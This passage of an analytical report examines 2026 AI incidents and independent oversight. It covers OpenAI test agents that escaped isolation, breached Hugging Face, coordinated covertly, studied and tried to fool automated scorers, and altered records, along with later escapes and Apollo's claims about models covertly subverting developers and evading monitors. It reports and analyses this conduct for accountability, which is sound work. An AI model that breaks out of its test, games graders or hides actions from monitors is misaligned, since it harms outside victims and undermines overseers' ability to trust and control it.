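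| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and announced the connection a day later. The quick announcement is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server and might soon have traced the attack themselves. OpenAI's admissions about May and June are better evidence, because outsiders could hardly have discovered that its staff had let a suspicious test continue. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

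### What the outside investigators could see

The Decoder reported that in late July METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the companies' own investigations. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI. Their joint report came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

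Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days' work at OpenAI over three visits, though they had planned only two days. They first worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the selection was incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. To check for themselves whether the transcripts were complete, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

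They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in complete isolation from one another.

Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

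OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It had the right to redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They wrote in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some wording and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the published wording may be gentler than it would otherwise have been.

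The agreed scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI set the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the models and what the agents had done. The investigators could not assess the warnings in May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore tell the public a lot about the agents but little about whether OpenAI had been careful, whereas air accident investigators can ask about an airline's maintenance without its permission.

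### Where the two accounts differ

| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the attack | Finding solutions to the test | Mainly learning how the automated scorer worked, in order to fool it |
| Impossible tasks in the test | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible |
| Altered records | No attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained altered entries, all apparently small trials |
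| Origins of the behaviour in training | Cheating and unauthorised probing increased during training | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues inferred the purpose of the attack from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and bring back a secret code as proof. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. But they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

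Hugging Face's investigators favored an explanation closer to OpenAI's, believing that the agents were after the test's reference solutions. But they reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the victim's side without seeing the agents' reasoning, so METR and Redwood had better evidence about the agents' purpose. The two explanations overlap, because OpenAI acknowledged that models had tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. The difference in emphasis matters because a developer can hide answers better from agents that look for them, but agents that research their grader cast doubt on the automated checks that developers use to supervise them.

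The statements about altered records are harder to reconcile. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the company's claims was not their job. But both teams found that the agents mostly tried to deceive automated scorers rather than people.

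### Incidents at other times and other companies

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The tests dated back to April, so some of what it disclosed was about three months old or more. Outsiders would need to know when Anthropic found each breach to tell whether it was slow to detect them or slow to disclose them. OpenAI had already received the first bad publicity, which probably made Anthropic's disclosure easier.

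In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite the report as evidence that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The institute doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to downplay such behaviour.

A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows both kinds of delay. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, the government waited 10 to 40 days for information it could have used to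 check and secure its systems. OpenAI was capable of reporting faster, since it had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it made the connection.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It said the models had accessed only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

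### Why honest disclosure can cost trust

News of an escaped agent gives people good reason to think less of a developer's controls. It also gives them better evidence than they had before, which can help them over time to tell careful developers from careless ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 20% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones have a serious incident in a given year. The table shows how confident a reader should be that a particular developer is careful.

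| What developers report | After an incident report | After a year without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every incident | 25% | 67% |
| Half of their incidents | 25% | 56% |
| Careful developers report all, careless ones a third | 50% | 50% |

If developers report every incident, a report halves the reader's confidence that a developer is careful, and a year without reports is evidence of care. If they report only half their incidents, a year without reports is much weaker evidence. In the last row, careful and careless developers publish reports equally often, so a report doesn't help the reader tell them apart. A reader who didn't know this would lower their confidence to 25% after a report, which would be unfair to the careful developers. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, so OpenAI's silence on 16 July was no evidence that its agents had stayed inside their test.

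A company that discloses an incident first can warn the victims, correct false rumours and show that it doesn't wait for others to expose it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI might have had a less friendly reception if Hugging Face had identified it first.

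Disclosing an incident hurts a company quickly, because bad news tends to lower trust more than good news raises it, and a detailed confession is useful to anyone preparing a lawsuit. A company that says nothing avoids both problems unless the incident is discovered. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the most open companies at a disadvantage unless concealment carries a larger penalty.

### The FTC inquiry and the California lawsuit

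Pressure from American officials began in August, when 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI says the model was internal and was never intended for release.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the inquiry had begun in the summer. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency wanted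 documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. These could let it compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its August account, OpenAI instead credited a 19 July alert from its own monitoring. Either way, Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI understood its own role in it.

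California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The total is not a count of successful attacks, and it depends on what counts as losing control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the total was also higher than outside researchers had found independently. If the figures are right, an official with legal powers learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed.

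California also alleges that OpenAI's new precautions fell short on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. In August the company had said that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It was still building tools to stop tests automatically when staff did not respond. If the allegation is true, OpenAI noticed the escape much faster than it had in July but was no faster at stopping it.

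The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The state's case relies partly on incidents that OpenAI itself disclosed, which may make other companies more reluctant to publish theirs. But the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, so the case also gives companies a reason not to withhold information.

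OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how it ran its tests. By mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

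## Evaluators inside the laboratories, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to admitting some. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These embedded evaluators would belong to an outside organisation but have access to a developer's internal systems, documents or employees.

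Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. These promises were fairly specific, so outsiders could compare the eventual agreements with them. Employees, for example, can usually search internal documents, follow their colleagues' discussions and ask whoever knows the answer to a question.

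On 29 September Anthropic and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Reuters noted that it contained nothing about how the reviews should work. A company could arguably satisfy it by having a consultant visit for a week and publish only with permission. The September pledges required much more, although a company that broke them would face little worse than criticism.

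### The dispute over publication

In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had rejected it in his essay. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

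The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would carry what they learned to rivals. These fears are reasonable because a method that makes training cheaper could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an evaluator who visits several developers in a year will learn things that each hides from the others. As precautions, the negotiators discussed letting a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

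Both precautions would make the evaluation worse. Engineers are less likely to describe a problem frankly when a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two developers at once would divide a profession of a few hundred people and make it harder for one evaluator to compare companies, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report in May.

A harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose a company's models have started to do much of its research. Competitors would like to know how the company managed it, and the public has an interest in knowing too, because research that speeds up sharply could advance faster than the safeguards. A contract cannot keep such a fact secret and also allow its publication.

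Anthropic told Reuters that the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply contradicts much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some cases, and a company that gives up approval of the full text can still redact important parts.

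In September evaluators published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

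Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Brundage and colleagues had made the same case for confidential review earlier in the year.

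METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR published that work in March. Under the new agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

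Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) remain off limits. Excluding customer data and privileged information is common in business, though a company can stretch legal privilege by routing awkward discussions through its lawyers. Excluding architecture could matter more for safety, because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, and evaluators who can't see the design might have to find that out indirectly.

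Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are a large improvement on those of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

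| Tier | Access | Publication rights | Evaluator named in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

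SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants approval over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Those reasons would justify a chance to correct factual mistakes before publication, but not a veto. The arrangement also gives first-tier evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides who moves up. A favourable first-tier report deserves less weight than a favourable report from METR, because an unfavourable first-tier report might never be published.

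In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. The work is to include adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

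### What METR could publish in November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Trade secrets and evidence of risk are hardest to separate on this subject. The assessment says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that might help its competitors move faster.

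For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its announcement of 15 October had allowed only narrowly defined redactions, and the terms here were perhaps broader because METR did some of the work under other terms. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

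Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Earlier in 2026, when METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research, readers could compare the criticism with the argument. In November they had to rely much more on METR's judgement and candour.

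The redactions may have been justified. If the evidence showed other developers how to automate their research, publishing it could have increased the danger METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping such methods secret, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular deletion. A second evaluator or a government body with the same access could say whether each redaction was necessary.

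Independent evaluation does not always reassure people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, credited outside evaluators with raising public awareness of the risks. It mentioned a recent report, presumably METR's, on how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development. The report had worried researchers about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI without people.

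### A pilot at OpenAI with tighter terms

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Altman promised it. It hosted one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research from 21 July, the day it told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, until 11 August. Reuters reported that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

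METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this, and OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary. The two evaluators could not decide on their own to tell readers that OpenAI had removed anything, although they had been free to do so in some earlier work. OpenAI had good reason to keep the full report private, since it could have guided attackers. But telling readers that details had been removed would not help an attacker, so security doesn't explain why the evaluators were restricted from doing so. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

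### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California sued the company the same day, but OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, so the lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements.

OpenAI gives each organisation what it thinks the assignment needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and the assessors' accounts of their terms.

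METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, especially failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. METR can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and reports from OpenAI's monitoring. It sets its own priorities, but only within this one run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

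Transluce, a research organisation, will look for gaps and possible improvements in the alignment tests that OpenAI gives its models late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could show the public how far to trust OpenAI's test results, if Transluce can publish the gaps it finds.

Goodfire's assignment is harder to describe as verification. Its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is supplementation, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that OpenAI considered buying is an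 odd choice to assess OpenAI, even though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, until about mid-March 2027 if the work began at the announcement. Apollo will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions the team could not assess.

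OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that staff routinely ignored a certain alarm, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's attestation or records of the ignored alarms. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, and the right to mention a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI to confirm what is true. But the rule works least well for things that nobody wrote down, which are what interviews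 are best at uncovering.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

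The first report will cover the first claim, and the second report will cover the other three. This method starts from statements that could be false and asks what evidence would show that they are, so readers can tell exactly what Apollo checked and more easily see what was left out. None of the four claims concerns stolen model weights, help for criminals or managers who overrule the safety team, so confirming all four would provide no evidence about those risks.

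Checking the claim about training requires access that outsiders have rarely had. Apollo Research had argued before the agreement that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, because much of the evidence appears during training. It proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's behaviour in training, the tasks and rewards it was given, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, if training rewarded a model for cheating on a coding task and hiding it, the records might show the reward even if the finished model hid its cheating too well for a test to catch. Apollo had announced that it intended to do such assessments, so it was promoting its own services, but the argument is sound. The assessments address the problem METR described in June, that a clean result before release could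 come from a safe model or a deceptive one.

The claims also depend on one another. A clean record of internal use means little unless the monitors would have noticed an attempt. If a model makes *k* attempts and the monitors catch each with probability *d*, the chance that they miss all of them is

P(no attempt caught) = (1 − d)^k

With three attempts, the chance of a falsely clean record is 0.1% if monitors catch 90% of attempts and 51% if they catch 20%. The formula assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent, but a trick that gets past a monitor once will probably do so again, so the real chance could be higher. Until Apollo has reported on whether subversion would be detectable, readers should therefore be cautious about any finding that none occurred.

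Under its general rules, Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. These rules address part of the independence question, but Apollo itself still has an interest in being invited back.

### The two arrangements compared

The table applies the five questions that separate verification from reassurance to METR's agreement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

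| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the claim specific enough to be false? | Varies: METR has a broad remit covering risks, incidents and practices | Yes: four stated claims |
| Can the evaluator see what would show it to be false? | Largely: access close to that of internal risk teams, except architecture, customer data and privileged material | Partly: selected models, training records and monitoring data, and mostly pre-approved staff |
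| Is the evaluator independent? | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but Anthropic chose it | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest, but OpenAI chose it |
| Can it publish a bad result? | Yes, with redactions that METR can publicly question | Yes, with redactions that Apollo can explain, and limits on using what employees say |
| Does a bad result have consequences? | Mainly bad publicity: METR does not decide on releases | Mainly bad publicity: Apollo does not decide on releases |

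Apollo's four claims make it hard for OpenAI to advertise a narrow success as a general one, but a fixed list works well only when the developer and the evaluator already know where the danger is. METR's wider access gives it a better chance of finding a problem that nobody thought to list. The Hugging Face investigation showed why that matters, because its agreed questions kept the investigators from assessing the warnings OpenAI had received in May.

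Neither arrangement attaches strong consequences to a bad finding. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, OpenAI could publish the report and continue as before. A favourable report would be stronger evidence if the developer had promised to pause any affected model until an evaluator had checked the repair.

### Criticisms and OpenAI's replies

Critics complained that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

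Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. The comparison is fair because "employee-like" was Altman's phrase. Internal messages can also show whether staff worried about a release that the official documents describe as routine.

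OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list and have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

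These replies are reasonable as a defence of a first attempt, but they don't show that OpenAI kept its promise. The lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse OpenAI from the standard its own chief executive set, and METR had published proposed terms a month earlier. Permission to ask for an interview also does little for an employee who wants to speak without managers knowing. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement connected the programme to the White House Accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the Accord but clearly didn't satisfy the pledge. He praised OpenAI, though, for choosing credible partners and useful investigations when nobody was forcing it to.

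Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's agreement on different grounds, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but Krell replied that big banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents and have to design their own tests, and he feared the result would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

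Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but auditors of large organisations never do. If METR draws its own random sample from a complete set of records, it can calculate how common a problem might be among the records it hasn't read. This method only works for frequent problems, not for something as rare as a single memo in which a manager overruled the safety team, and it fails if the company decides which records to sample from. Krell's more practical suggestion was that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

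The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't send the examiner away, whereas METR depends on an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event, told Reuters that without standards the laboratories could control evaluators' access, which would give the laboratories leverage over what gets reported. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work can meet the first criterion but will struggle to meet the second completely.

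Other security specialists were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the METR agreement "the best news I've seen all week", because companies rarely give an outsider this much access voluntarily. Despite his doubts, Krell also thought the agreement was better than none.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators need employees willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers gave very different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

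Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", without saying what he had done or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

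OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied firing the three researchers, or ever firing anyone, for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor models, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement.

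Outsiders can't tell who is right. All three researchers had recently voiced alarm in public. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak as saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This fits the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of its critics, but it also shows that the company had tolerated his public criticism before. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. If so, the researchers' account leaves out something important, but OpenAI has given the public no way to check.

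Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced in November. Korbak still considered the programme a retreat. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". He is hardly neutral after his dismissal, but the published terms support him on access.

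The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who hears that colleagues were dismissed after dealing with an outside evaluator, but doesn't know exactly which rule they broke, will be careful about answering the next evaluator's questions. Wang warned of this effect. OpenAI could reduce it, without revealing anything about the three dismissed employees, by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and letting someone outside management decide whether an employee has broken them.

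### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the Accord. Because the Accord set no terms, their signatures don't show whether they will admit evaluators to their offices, let them question staff or allow them to publish a bad result.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have some experience of outside scrutiny. METR lists Google DeepMind and Meta as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. Google and Meta also took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report in May, and Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that month to government testing. But a company can provide models and answer questions without giving outsiders anything like the access METR has at Anthropic.

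A competitor that automated its research as quickly as Anthropic, with no evaluator inside, would have avoided the concern that METR's November assessment raised.

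## What opinion polls show up to December 2026

On 30 September 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards. These figures don't show that verification would raise trust, because people can want a company checked without intending to trust it afterwards. To find out whether it would, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after a check, and ask it of people who had heard about the check. Hardly any polls about AI come close to doing this.

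### How much people trust AI companies

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults online for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. When asked about developing AI, 50% had that much confidence in university researchers, 49% in the military and 44% in tech companies. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all. The survey closely followed a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, but a pilot a year earlier had already found unusually low confidence in the company.

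In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% did not have much and 45% had none.

The 41% and 24% figures come from different questions, one about tech companies and the other about the people who lead AI companies, so they don't show that trust fell by 17 points. Such differences affect people's answers. In 2018, for example, people had less confidence in each large company they were asked about by name than in "tech companies" as a group.

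Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on the leaders of AI companies. But the polling firm Morning Consult offered "don't know" as an answer in a poll published in January by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies. When asked about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 44% chose "don't know", compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Many of the people who told Quinnipiac that they had little trust in AI leaders may know nothing about them. Such distrust is reasonable, but it can be easier to change than distrust that comes from being let down.

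*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives another example. In May, Morning Consult showed 1,048 American adults a list of statements about AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. The 12% sounds even worse than Quinnipiac's result, but most people endorsed neither statement.

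Trust in AI products is also low, but many people use them anyway. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Yet 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. A developer therefore can't cite its growing number of users as evidence that people trust it.

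In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Checks on a single developer can address only part of the worry about people using AI to do harm, for example by testing whether criminals can get past the developer's safeguards.

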